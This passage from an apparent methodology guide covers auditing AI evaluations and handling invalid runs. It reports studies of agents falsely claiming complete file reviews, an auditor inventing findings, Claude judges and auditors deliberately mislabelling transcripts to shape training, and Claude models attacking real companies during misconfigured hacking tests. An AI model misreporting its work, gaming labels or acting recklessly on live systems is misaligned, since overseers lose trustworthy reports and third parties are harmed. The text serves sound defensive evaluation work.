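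In an earlier version of the experiment, the auditor's prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, which was false for the clean episodes. The auditor accepted the statement in 62.3% of silent clean episodes with the GPT agents and 83.3% with the Claude agents. Arslan disclosed the mistake and drew no conclusion from those runs about how often auditors invent defects, since the auditor was accepting what it had been told. In episodes that did contain a defect, the auditor also identified the right step less often with the GPT agents, 26.0% of the time under the prompt that asserted a defect and 38.2% under the neutral one. With the Claude agents, the wording made no difference.

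To test how much the auditor depended on the agents' conclusions, Arslan kept the observations in the agents' reports but deleted the step at which they suspected the problem had begun. The table shows how often the auditor then found the true step.

| Model running the six agents | Agents' suggestions | With the suggestions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | All wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
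| GPT-4.1 Mini | Included the true step | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included the true step | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the GPT agents were all wrong, the auditor was right much less often than the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. The same auditor got 60.3% of these episodes right from the original documents, so the evidence wasn't the main obstacle.

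Deleting the suggestions also has a cost, because some of them are right. If the agents are wrong in a share $w$ of episodes, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}.$$

With the figures above, deletion helps once $w$ exceeds about 25%. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5% of the episodes in which they made a suggestion, so deletion helped their auditor. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27%, so the gains and losses from deletion nearly cancelled.

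A stronger auditor doesn't solve the problem. Deletion also helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents were wrong, by 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points. In a second simulation, of a chain of software companies that build, test and release a program, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points, and deletion did no clear harm when the agents were right. Both environments are synthetic, and most of these analyses were exploratory. Arslan set out to test whether agents report fewer problems when they share responsibility, particularly in longer chains, and the data did not support this. However, the effect of deletion appeared with four auditors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

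An evaluator seldom knows how often the agents' explanations are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to have the auditor write its finding from the tool calls and their output before showing it the agent's explanation. If the auditor then changes its finding, it should state which evidence led to the change.

### Trusting a file that is out of date

An auditor that ignores other agents can still be misled by a file, since a README or a saved tool result may be out of date. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark that tests how agents handle such material. Each case contains a plausible but false claim about the environment, a wrong action that follows from it, and a way for the agent to discover the truth. In one example, a user asks the agent to upload a payment report to a certain address, but a notice wrongly lists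 that address as no longer in use and recommends another.

The researchers ran 14 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each of 55 cases. The agent followed the false claim in 3,206 of the 3,850 runs (83.3%). The rate ranged from 55.3% for the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, to 96.4% for the worst.

Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as stress tests and used feedback from each round of runs to guide the next round of cases, so these figures don't estimate how often agents are misled in ordinary work. The agents also had a job to finish and no instruction to look for errors. An auditor that knows to be suspicious might check more often, but EnvTrustBench did not test auditors.

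An auditing agent that checks carefully in one scenario may not do so in another. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead. It read a downloaded helper script, saw that running it would overwrite the decision, and consulted the current records instead. It avoided being misled in all 25 runs of that scenario. But in two other scenarios, one about a billing ledger and one about a login library, the model in the same setup followed the false claim every time.

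The scaffold will probably not force an auditing agent to verify its claims about the environment. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source scaffolds and found that all of them can require approval before an agent acts, but none can make the agent verify a claim before relying on it. The evaluator therefore has to ask for verification explicitly. For each fact about the environment, the auditor should record where it came from and when, and test it directly if possible.

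A direct test shows the environment's current state. If the auditor is investigating a run from last month, today's container may have different packages and network rules, so a new test could be as misleading as an old file. For past runs, the auditor should use the settings that the harness saved with the run, or rebuild the environment from them.

### Claiming checks it did not make

A report of "no problems found" is useful only if the auditor looked for problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have reviewed files they never opened. They gave 12 models five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a set of mathematical proofs, and a software team's backlog of work. All the files for each job fit in every model's context window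 (the text it can take in at once). The researchers prompted the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

A program used the tool records to work out which files each agent had seen. It counted a file as opened if the records contained even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model compared each agent's final report with the program's list and classified what the agent had claimed. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files.

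| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything.

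Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The mix of jobs may also affect the factor of 1.8. More directly, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it and 1.8% when they hadn't, so a log of what an auditor opened is a good guide to what it could have found.

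Dividing the work among several agents improves coverage but not honesty. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to use subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job). Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A lead agent may simply pass on what its subagents tell it, which would be the same error Arslan's auditor made. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

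The rates come from five demanding tasks. The researchers made the file sets large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. An auditor would probably do better with ten short files, but auditing an evaluation often means reading hundreds of long transcripts, which is closer to the conditions under which these agents failed.

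Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. When the files are transcripts, the evaluator should therefore count the lines or messages read as well as the files opened, particularly since the decisive step may come near the end of a long run.

### Inventing findings

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them (*When Auditors Fabricate*, 2026). Each paper contained a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed ("robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They gave the model links to the papers, one at a time or in batches.

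| Condition | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches (7 papers and 3 papers) | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large condition (six batches of 8 papers) | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large condition, the model failed to read the papers but still returned complete tables of findings, with page numbers and reasons. Its output did not disclose the failure. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of the papers. The model had apparently inferred what kind of error the researchers wanted and made up more examples.

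Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the workload, but their design can't establish this. The batches in the large condition had eight papers each, and the model found 15 of the 21 errors in one of the small batches, which had seven. One extra paper is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.8%. The model may have lost track as the work piled up over several batches, or it may have failed to open the links, which the researchers name as the main rival explanation. They also tested only one model, once per condition. The study is good evidence that an auditor can invent findings instead of admitting failure, but its evidence about how large a batch is safe is weak.

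Their remedy works whatever the cause was. A reported finding claims that a document contains particular words, and a program can check that by searching for them. This check would have rejected the findings about the squirrel and the toaster. Putting the document's text directly into the prompt, or confirming from the tool log that it arrived, would also rule out a failed download.

A search can't tell whether a genuine quotation is evidence of a problem. On one paper, the model reported six errors, none of them planted. They may have been real mistakes by the paper's authors, and settling that would have taken an expert. The search also does nothing for errors the auditor missed, and plausible errors were the easiest to miss. In the first two conditions, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. (With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.)

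### Contradicting its own simulation

When the auditor simulates the environment, it can create the fault it later reports. Suppose it shows the target a folder with three files, then returns "file not found" when the target opens one of them. The target may conclude it is in a test, or it may waste effort on the missing file and look incompetent. If the same auditor then writes the report, it may attribute the problem to the target.

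The risk grows with the length and complexity of the scenario. In one scenario by Lynch and colleagues, one Petri auditor played at least four employees and the leadership of an AI company over several simulated days. It had to keep the shared folders, the messages and what each person knew consistent. None of the studies discussed here measures how often auditors fail at this, though Kissane and colleagues' more complicated audits drew slightly more complaints about inconsistent tool results.

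The way the auditor plays its characters can also change the result without any contradiction. That scenario tests whether an assistant that discovers the company is misreporting a safety test will leak the evidence. The auditor's instructions said that no character should suggest going outside the company. Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed information externally more often in earlier versions, which had a more active human go-between. An auditor that broke its instructions by having a colleague hint at a leak could therefore produce misconduct that the target would not have started by itself.

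The simplest protection is to reduce how much the auditor has to remember. The harness can keep simulated files, emails and calendar entries in real storage, so that a file the auditor creates is still there at the next request. A program can compare new tool results with earlier ones and flag any file that disappears without a delete command. A different model should check the auditor's messages against the scenario's rules and label the transcript, because the auditor may interpret its messages as it intended them instead of as written.

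### Choosing a verdict for its consequences

An auditor can also understand a transcript correctly and still give the wrong label on purpose. Lynch and colleagues first suspected this when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge mislabelled transcripts in which Claude models had stopped or delayed experiments that would harm fictional AI subjects. They tested this with 18 transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten involved experiments meant to distress AI models, and eight involved surveillance of citizens. The judge only had to say whether the target had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

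In the standard prompt, the judge read that transcripts with this label would become negative examples in training, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A reversed prompt attached this consequence to the label "compliant" instead, and another version left it out. Each judge made 90 calls with each version.

| Judge | Wrong label, standard consequence | Wrong label, no stated consequence | No usable label, standard consequence and tighter rubric |
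|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 37.8% |

Reversing the consequence reduced wrong labels from 85.6% to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and from 74.4% to 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and the correct label did not change, so the stated use of the label must have influenced the verdict. This fits the reasoning of some judges, who wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", then objected that this label would train away behaviour they considered right.

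A judge with a consistent view of what compliance means would give the same label whatever happened to it afterwards. This is true even if "compliant" is a defensible label for a model that refuses a bad instruction. Lynch and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about a handful of the transcripts.

#### A tighter rubric and a way to abstain

Some wrong labels remained when the prompt stated no consequence. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judge had usually reinterpreted the question, for example by counting a refusal as compliance with a higher safety rule. A tighter rubric closed this loophole by specifying that a model is non-compliant if it refuses, delays or questions an instruction, even for ethical reasons. With this rubric, wrong labels under the standard consequence fell to 6.7% for Mythos Preview and to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude judges.

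However, many judges stopped giving usable labels, mostly because they refused. Opus 4.8 was the exception and labelled 92.2% of its calls correctly. For Mythos Preview, the percentages work out to about 6 wrong labels, 16 correct ones and 68 calls with no label. An evaluator who discarded those 68 calls might still report an error rate of 6.7%, which is the share of all 90 calls labelled wrongly, even though 27% of the 22 remaining labels were wrong.

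The researchers also gave the judges an explicit option to decline, with the original rubric, and the Claude judges used it most of the time. Under the standard consequence, wrong labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but every verdict these judges gave was wrong. Abstaining is much better than a false label, because the evaluator then knows that a person has to read the transcript. But the evaluator can't treat abstentions as missing at random and calculate rates from the rest.

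#### A token limit that hid part of the effect

As the judge, Opus 4.8 mislabeled 74.4% of calls when each call was limited to 32,000 tokens, and almost no labels were missing. With the researchers' original limit of 10,000, the measured rate was only 50.0%, because some deliberations ran out of tokens before Opus gave a label. It seems to have deliberated longest when it was about to give a wrong label. Evaluators should therefore give calls without an answer the same attention as wrong answers, and repeat them with a higher limit before calculating anything.

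#### The same effect in auditors

Lynch and colleagues then tested Petri auditors, with ten runs for each auditor and each consequence. In each run, the auditor carried out a whole scenario with a target, then wrote a report and a label.

| Auditor | Wrong label, standard consequence | Wrong label, reversed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0% |
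| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% |

Ten runs give only rough rates. The 95% intervals for the standard consequence are about 72% to 100% for Opus 4.6, 40% to 89% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% to 28% for GPT-5.4. For both Claude models, the difference between the two consequences is still far too large to be due to chance.

In one run, the Opus 4.6 auditor accurately described how the target had cancelled an experiment and held firm under pressure, then labelled it "compliant". Anyone reading the report would have noticed the mismatch, but it would have been missed if a program had collected only the labels. A simple safeguard is to have a second model label the run from the report alone, without knowing the first label or what the label is used for, and to send disagreements to a person.

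#### Why this doesn't rank developers

Judges from other developers did much better under the standard consequence. Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1% of calls, GPT-5.5 11.1%, DeepSeek V4 12.2% and Kimi K2.6 14.4%. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important, and the target in all of them was a Claude model. They did not search equally hard for subjects on which GPT or Gemini might skew their labels. The results are therefore better suited to comparing the same judge under different stated consequences than to comparing judges with each other. An evaluator who switches to GPT-5.4 because of its 0% rate has no evidence that it would be impartial on other subjects.

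An auditor can learn how its labels will be used from its files and tools, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In another test, Opus 4.7 worked as a coding agent that had to label transcripts before a training deadline. It learned from the project's documentation what the labels were for, and submitted false ones. Evaluators need to search the auditor's files and tools for cues, as they do the target's. If the labels' use is too obvious to hide, the evaluator can run the auditor twice on the same test transcripts, changing the stated consequence between runs. Labels that change with the consequence are unreliable.

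### How much the record matters

Auditors can also do very well. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code in an organised record. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an auditor to find the false ones. With access to the record, an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965. (F1 combines the share of an auditor's flags that are correct with the share of errors it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

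With only the report, the same auditor scored 0.268, below the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims without reading them. Even a capable auditor has little evidence to work with if it sees only another agent's summary.

The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors did worse on records from two other research agents, where the evidence was often present but scattered. In one case, a report had lost its warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to test it, and all three auditors missed the omission. The researchers were also evaluating their own system, and half of the claims were false, far more than an auditor would normally meet. So 0.965 is achievable under good conditions but isn't a rate to expect elsewhere.

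One of their audits correctly found that the research agent had downloaded held-out test data, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the previous checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. In another session, a participant disputed an error that the auditor had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper. The auditor recognised that the two numbers measured different things and correctly withdrew its finding. But an auditor that withdraws a finding after a good objection might also do so after a bad one, so disputes should be settled by the evidence rather than the auditor's last answer.

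### A procedure for verifying an auditor

1. Word the prompt neutrally. It should say that there may or may not be a fault, and that finding none is an acceptable result.
2. Leave out what the verdict is for, and remove documents that reveal it.
3. Give the auditor a few transcripts or files at a time, with the text supplied directly, and start each batch in a new session.
4. Require the command and its output for every claim about the environment, and the message number and exact words for every claim about a transcript.
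5. Let the auditor answer "cannot tell", and count these answers separately.
6. Recheck the claims with a program, using logs that the auditor can't edit.
7. Mix in cases with known faults and cases with none.

The safe number of transcripts per batch is unknown, so the evaluator has to find it by planting faults in batches of different sizes. Small batches also let the program compare each report with a short list of files and show which ones the auditor skipped.

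What the program does depends on the claim:

| The auditor's claim | The check |
|---|---|
| "The container has no internet access" | Repeat the connection test from inside the container |
| "I read all 40 transcripts" | Compare the transcripts with the text in the auditor's tool output |
| "The agent opened the answer file at step 112" | Look up step 112 in the original transcript |
| "The agent wrote that the task was impossible" | Search the transcript for the quoted words |
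| "The answer key contradicts the policy" | Confirm both quotations, then have a person read the two passages |

A claim with no support in the auditor's log is unproven, but it may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) checks support and truth separately when it evaluates financial agents' answers. One step looks for evidence in the agent's own record, not counting the agent's reasoning or restatements. Another compares the claim with outside sources and calls it false only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. If the benchmark had treated every unsupported claim as false, between 42.72% and 91.45% of its flags would have been false alarms. An evaluator can likewise send an unsupported claim back for evidence before rejecting it. A claim can also match the log and still be false because the tool output behind it was wrong, so the program should repeat a test where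 it can, and not only confirm that the auditor ran it.

Planted faults should resemble real ones and differ from each other. The absurd phrases in the academic papers were easy to imitate, and "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 phrases the researchers scored. Better choices for an evaluation setup are a wrong entry in an answer key, an open network connection or a tool that fails halfway through a run.

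The clean cases need variety too. In Arslan's experiment, the auditor would have scored perfectly on a test that used only clean episodes in which the agent raised no alarm. It made mistakes when an agent had raised a false alarm, so some clean cases should contain one, such as a transcript in which the agent says a working tool is broken.

A small set of such cases can show that an auditor is unreliable, but a perfect result doesn't prove that it is reliable. If the auditor finds all 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 86%. If it raises no false alarms in 20 clean cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, most of its flags would be wrong when real faults are rare. The evaluator should therefore have a person confirm any finding that would change a score or remove a run.

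## Deciding which runs are invalid and finding all of them

A confirmed fault doesn't invalidate every run it was present in. Suppose a container that should have been offline had internet access. An agent that never tried to connect would have done the same in an offline container, so its score is still valid. But if an agent downloaded something, its score may be due to the download.

The evaluator can sort the runs by asking four questions about each:

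1. What claim is the run supposed to support?
2. What exactly was wrong with the setup?
3. Could the fault have changed what this run shows about the claim?
4. Is the run therefore valid, invalid or uncertain, and for what reason?

The third question is about what could have happened, because few evaluators can repeat every doubtful run without the fault. But there should be a definite point in the run where the fault took effect. For example, if a grader wrongly rejects answers that end with a space, only runs with such answers are doubtful.

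"Uncertain" is for cases where the record doesn't show whether the run is valid, such as when the transcript ends just as the agent opens a suspicious page. Evaluators who count these runs as valid benefit from keeping poor records, but counting them all as invalid makes it too easy to discard inconvenient results.

A reason code next to each label lets other people check the decision. The codes below apply to the claim that an agent can repair a set of bugs without seeing the published fixes.

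| Reason code | What happened | Usual label for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The agent read a published fix or a stored solution | Invalid if it passed |
| Grader | The grader gave the wrong verdict | Valid after regrading |
| Breakage | A tool, package or provider failed | Invalid if the agent needed it and failed |
| Description | The instructions described the environment wrongly | Invalid if the agent acted on the error |
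| Cue | The agent recognised a test | Valid, unless it may have failed on purpose |
| Rule | The agent broke a stated rule | Invalid if the forbidden step could have helped it pass |
| Record | Part of the transcript is missing | Uncertain |

As with the "vulnfactory" run, a run that is invalid for one claim may support another. If an agent opens an answer file it was told to leave alone, its pass is no evidence that it can repair bugs. The run is still good evidence about whether the agent obeys such instructions, provided the instruction was clear.

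### Whether an unintended solution counts

People disagree about whether to count a pass that an agent reached in an unintended way. Some argue that the agent still got the result, and that finding an easier way is itself a skill. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a version of this view, the objection that outcomes are what ultimately matter. NIST argues against counting these passes because they may not generalise beyond the test, and because counting them penalises models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

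Much of the disagreement about which runs are invalid goes away once the evaluator writes down the claim the runs are meant to support and asks whether an agent could take the same route in the setting where the claim will be applied.

| Claim | Does a pass by an unintended route count? |
|---|---|
| The agent can repair bugs that nobody has fixed | No, if it copied a published fix |
| The agent can take this kind of server offline | Yes, if the same method would work on real servers |
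| The agent can exploit this particular vulnerability | No, if it got in another way |
| The agent can get out of this container | Yes, because finding such a route is what the claim is about |
| Model A is more skilled than model B | Only if both were free to use the route, and even then the result may partly reflect willingness |

The case for counting success by any route is strongest in tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who discards a successful break-in because the agent took an unexpected route could tell a government that a model is safer than it is. But this argument applies only to routes a real attacker would have. An attacker can look up general techniques, but won't find a published walkthrough for a company that nobody has broken into yet.

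A success also shows only the ability the agent used. In some hacking tests in 2026, agents broke into a real company's website instead of the simulated target. The firm that built the tests says the site lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it. Those runs show that the agents could get into a poorly protected site, but not that they could complete the longer, harder simulated exercise.

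The outcome of a run may not show whether an agent is safe to use, even when it shows what the agent can do. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. It gets the same score as an agent that never considered deception.

NIST's view is the better default for most capability scores, because people usually read them as predictions about new tasks. This doesn't mean a pass that used a shortcut should be rescored as a failure, since the agent may have been able to solve the task without the shortcut, as in most of Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns.

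### Keeping the result from choosing the exclusions

An evaluator can unintentionally bias a score by looking harder for faults in some runs than in others. Suppose an agent passes 100 of 200 runs, but provider errors caused 20 of the failures and leaked answers helped with 20 of the passes. An evaluator who checks only the failures will exclude 20 of them and report 100 passes out of 180, or 56%. One who checks only the passes will report 80 out of 180, or 44%. Checking both equally carefully gives 80 out of 160, or 50%.

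The exclusion rule can also bias the score if it depends on whether the agent passed. Suppose an agent reads a leaked answer in ten runs, then passes six and fails four. Each failure is sound evidence by itself, because the agent failed even with help. But if the evaluator drops the six passes and keeps the four failures, the score will probably be too low, since the agent might have passed some of the six without help. It is usually better to exclude all ten from the main estimate, which means deciding whether to exclude a run separately from how to label it.

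Writing the rules before the first run, as described earlier, prevents some of these problems. Others depend on how people apply the rules:

- Reviewers shouldn't know which model produced a run or how it scored. The harness can remove the model's name and the grader's verdict from a copy of each transcript and mix runs from different models. To judge a grading fault, a reviewer has to see the verdict, but can first record a decision about the environment without it. (Blinding reviewers is never perfect, because some models have a recognisable style.)
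- Every model should get the same rule and the same amount of scrutiny. A company that reads 200 transcripts from a competitor's model and 20 from its own will find more faults in the competitor's runs, even if the faults are equally common in both. If a task has a wrong answer key, it should come out for every model, including the ones that passed.
- Reruns need a limit and shouldn't depend on the score. A fair policy is to rerun every run with the fault once, passes included, and keep the new result whatever it is.

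Evaluators can't write a rule in advance for a fault they haven't imagined. When they find one, someone who hasn't seen the scores should write the rule from a description of the fault, and the evaluator should finalize the rule before calculating its effect on the results. If the evaluator has a stake in the outcome, it also helps to have an outsider review the decisions.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

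Irregular is an Israeli security company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during Irregular's tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it.

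Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a further mistake. The company invented a name for the target in one exercise and failed to notice during its background check that the name matched a real domain. In a small fraction of runs, agents targeted the real site. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls for these tests had not been set up as intended.

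Other developers had used the same tests. OpenAI had also told its models that they had no internet access, and it learned of the mistake when Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta confirmed a case in early August, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told the developers in late July, so the public learned of Google's case about seven weeks after Google did.

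The fault had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. (Those models had exploited an unknown vulnerability, whereas Claude went through a connection that was already open.) Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest of the three dated from April, and a fourth, found in August, dated from January.

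The first known incident therefore happened about six months before anyone noticed the open connection, though it may not have been open the whole time. Lahav says the repair took less than a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity themselves.

### What the affected runs can still show

The four incidents involved seven runs, and in four of those runs Claude attacked the same organisation. The seven runs are invalid as evidence of whether Claude could solve the exercises, because Claude left the simulated network and its instructions had described the environment wrongly.

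These runs also can't serve as examples of an agent breaking a stated rule, because, according to Anthropic, none of the four prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The remaining question about Claude's conduct is whether it knowingly attacked real systems.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It later withdrew part of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It concluded that the runs showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

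The change came from experiments on the saved transcripts. Anthropic restarted a model partway through its run, edited the evidence in front of it, and recorded what it did next. Each model gave a different picture:

- Claude Mythos 5 had insisted throughout that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of continuations in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.
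- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. In most of the restarted runs, it continued the attack, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

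These results make it hard to excuse Mythos 5's conduct as an honest mistake, but they don't show how often it would act this way in ordinary use. Every continuation began in the middle of a run that was already going wrong, and a model may carry on with what it was doing. Anthropic found signs of this tendency in all three models. The results for the internal model also show that one run can establish little about a model's conduct, good or bad.

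Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these runs. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If the label for such a run depends on what the agent believed, and nobody has tested that yet, the run should probably be labeled "uncertain" at first.

### From one run to every run with the same fault

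To find the other affected runs, the evaluator first has to identify what they have in common. Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three original incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. These statements are hard to reconcile. An evaluator who checked only the scenario with the unlucky company name would have missed two of Anthropic's three incidents. All three shared the open connection, so that is the property to search for.

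The next task is to list every run that had the fault. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and the January incident was among them. A list based on what people believe about the setup can repeat the mistake that caused the fault, because the people involved had also believed that the machines were offline.

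A better list comes from the settings that the harness saved with each run. Besides the versions and network rules, a commentary in SC Media recommends recording the permitted targets, the model's safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and an identifier for the stored evidence. One query can then find the runs that used a faulty configuration, so no one has to reconstruct the history from logs that may no longer exist.

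Anthropic could search for incidents because it had kept the transcripts, even those of runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. After the fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

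Searching for signs of the fault makes more sense than searching for suspicious behaviour, at least in a hacking test. Irregular points out that its logs are full of attacks because its tests require them, so ordinary security monitoring raises alarms constantly. The unintended attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

The agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But on the internal research model's transcript, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A careful search should therefore check each transcript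 both with and without the reasoning.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check on a search, but four cases are very few. A search that has a chance $s$ of finding each incident will find all four with probability $s^4$. This is still 5% when $s$ is about 0.47, so a search that misses half of all incidents could pass. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search, which makes the check easier to pass. Planting artificial cases, as one would to test an auditor, would give a better estimate of $s$.

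Dividing the six runs in the first report by 141,006 gives about one in 23,500, which is not a reliable failure rate. BTW Media objects that the 141,006 describes the extent of a search. The runs differed in model, date, configuration and opportunity, and four of the six reached the same organisation. Six is also too low to be a count of invalid runs, because Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into someone else's system. A run in which Claude used the open connection to look up a solution would be just as invalid as evidence of capability, but would not be counted.

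The number of incidents depends on what you count. Irregular argues that the developers' cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replies in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right for most purposes. Irregular may have had one fault to repair, but each organisation whose systems an agent entered suffered a separate incident, and an evaluator has to judge every run.

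Woodward also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a real domain that was not widely known, or someone registering the domain after the test was built. Irregular plans to recheck its names before each run, but Woodward points out that this directly addresses only the third. Until Irregular says which explanation applies, nobody outside the company can tell which earlier tests to check for the same mistake.

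A search for break-ins alone would also have grouped together runs with different faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model's conduct may be equally worrying, but the institute had given it internet access on purpose, so that access is no reason to call the run invalid.

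When several customers share a test environment, no single customer can trace a fault in it alone. Irregular knew which developers had used its tests, but in early August it declined to tell Martin whether any others had been affected besides the three then known. SC Media's commentary suggests that contracts should require a vendor to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was discovered in someone else's test. Customers should also have the right to ask which of their past runs were affected.

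An evaluator can search its own records without waiting for a vendor. After the summer's disclosures, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its evaluations and reported no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

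## Reporting invalidated runs and the estimates that depend on them

Deleting invalid runs and calculating the score from the rest can bias the score even if every run is labelled correctly, because the deleted runs usually differ from the others in ways that affect the score. If the report doesn't mention the deletion, readers can't allow for the bias.

Agents may look up leaked answers mostly on tasks they can't solve, because an agent that can solve a task has little reason to search for the answer. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, opened a walkthrough only after more than 200 messages of work on its puzzle. If so, deleting such runs raises the score, because most of those attempts would have failed.

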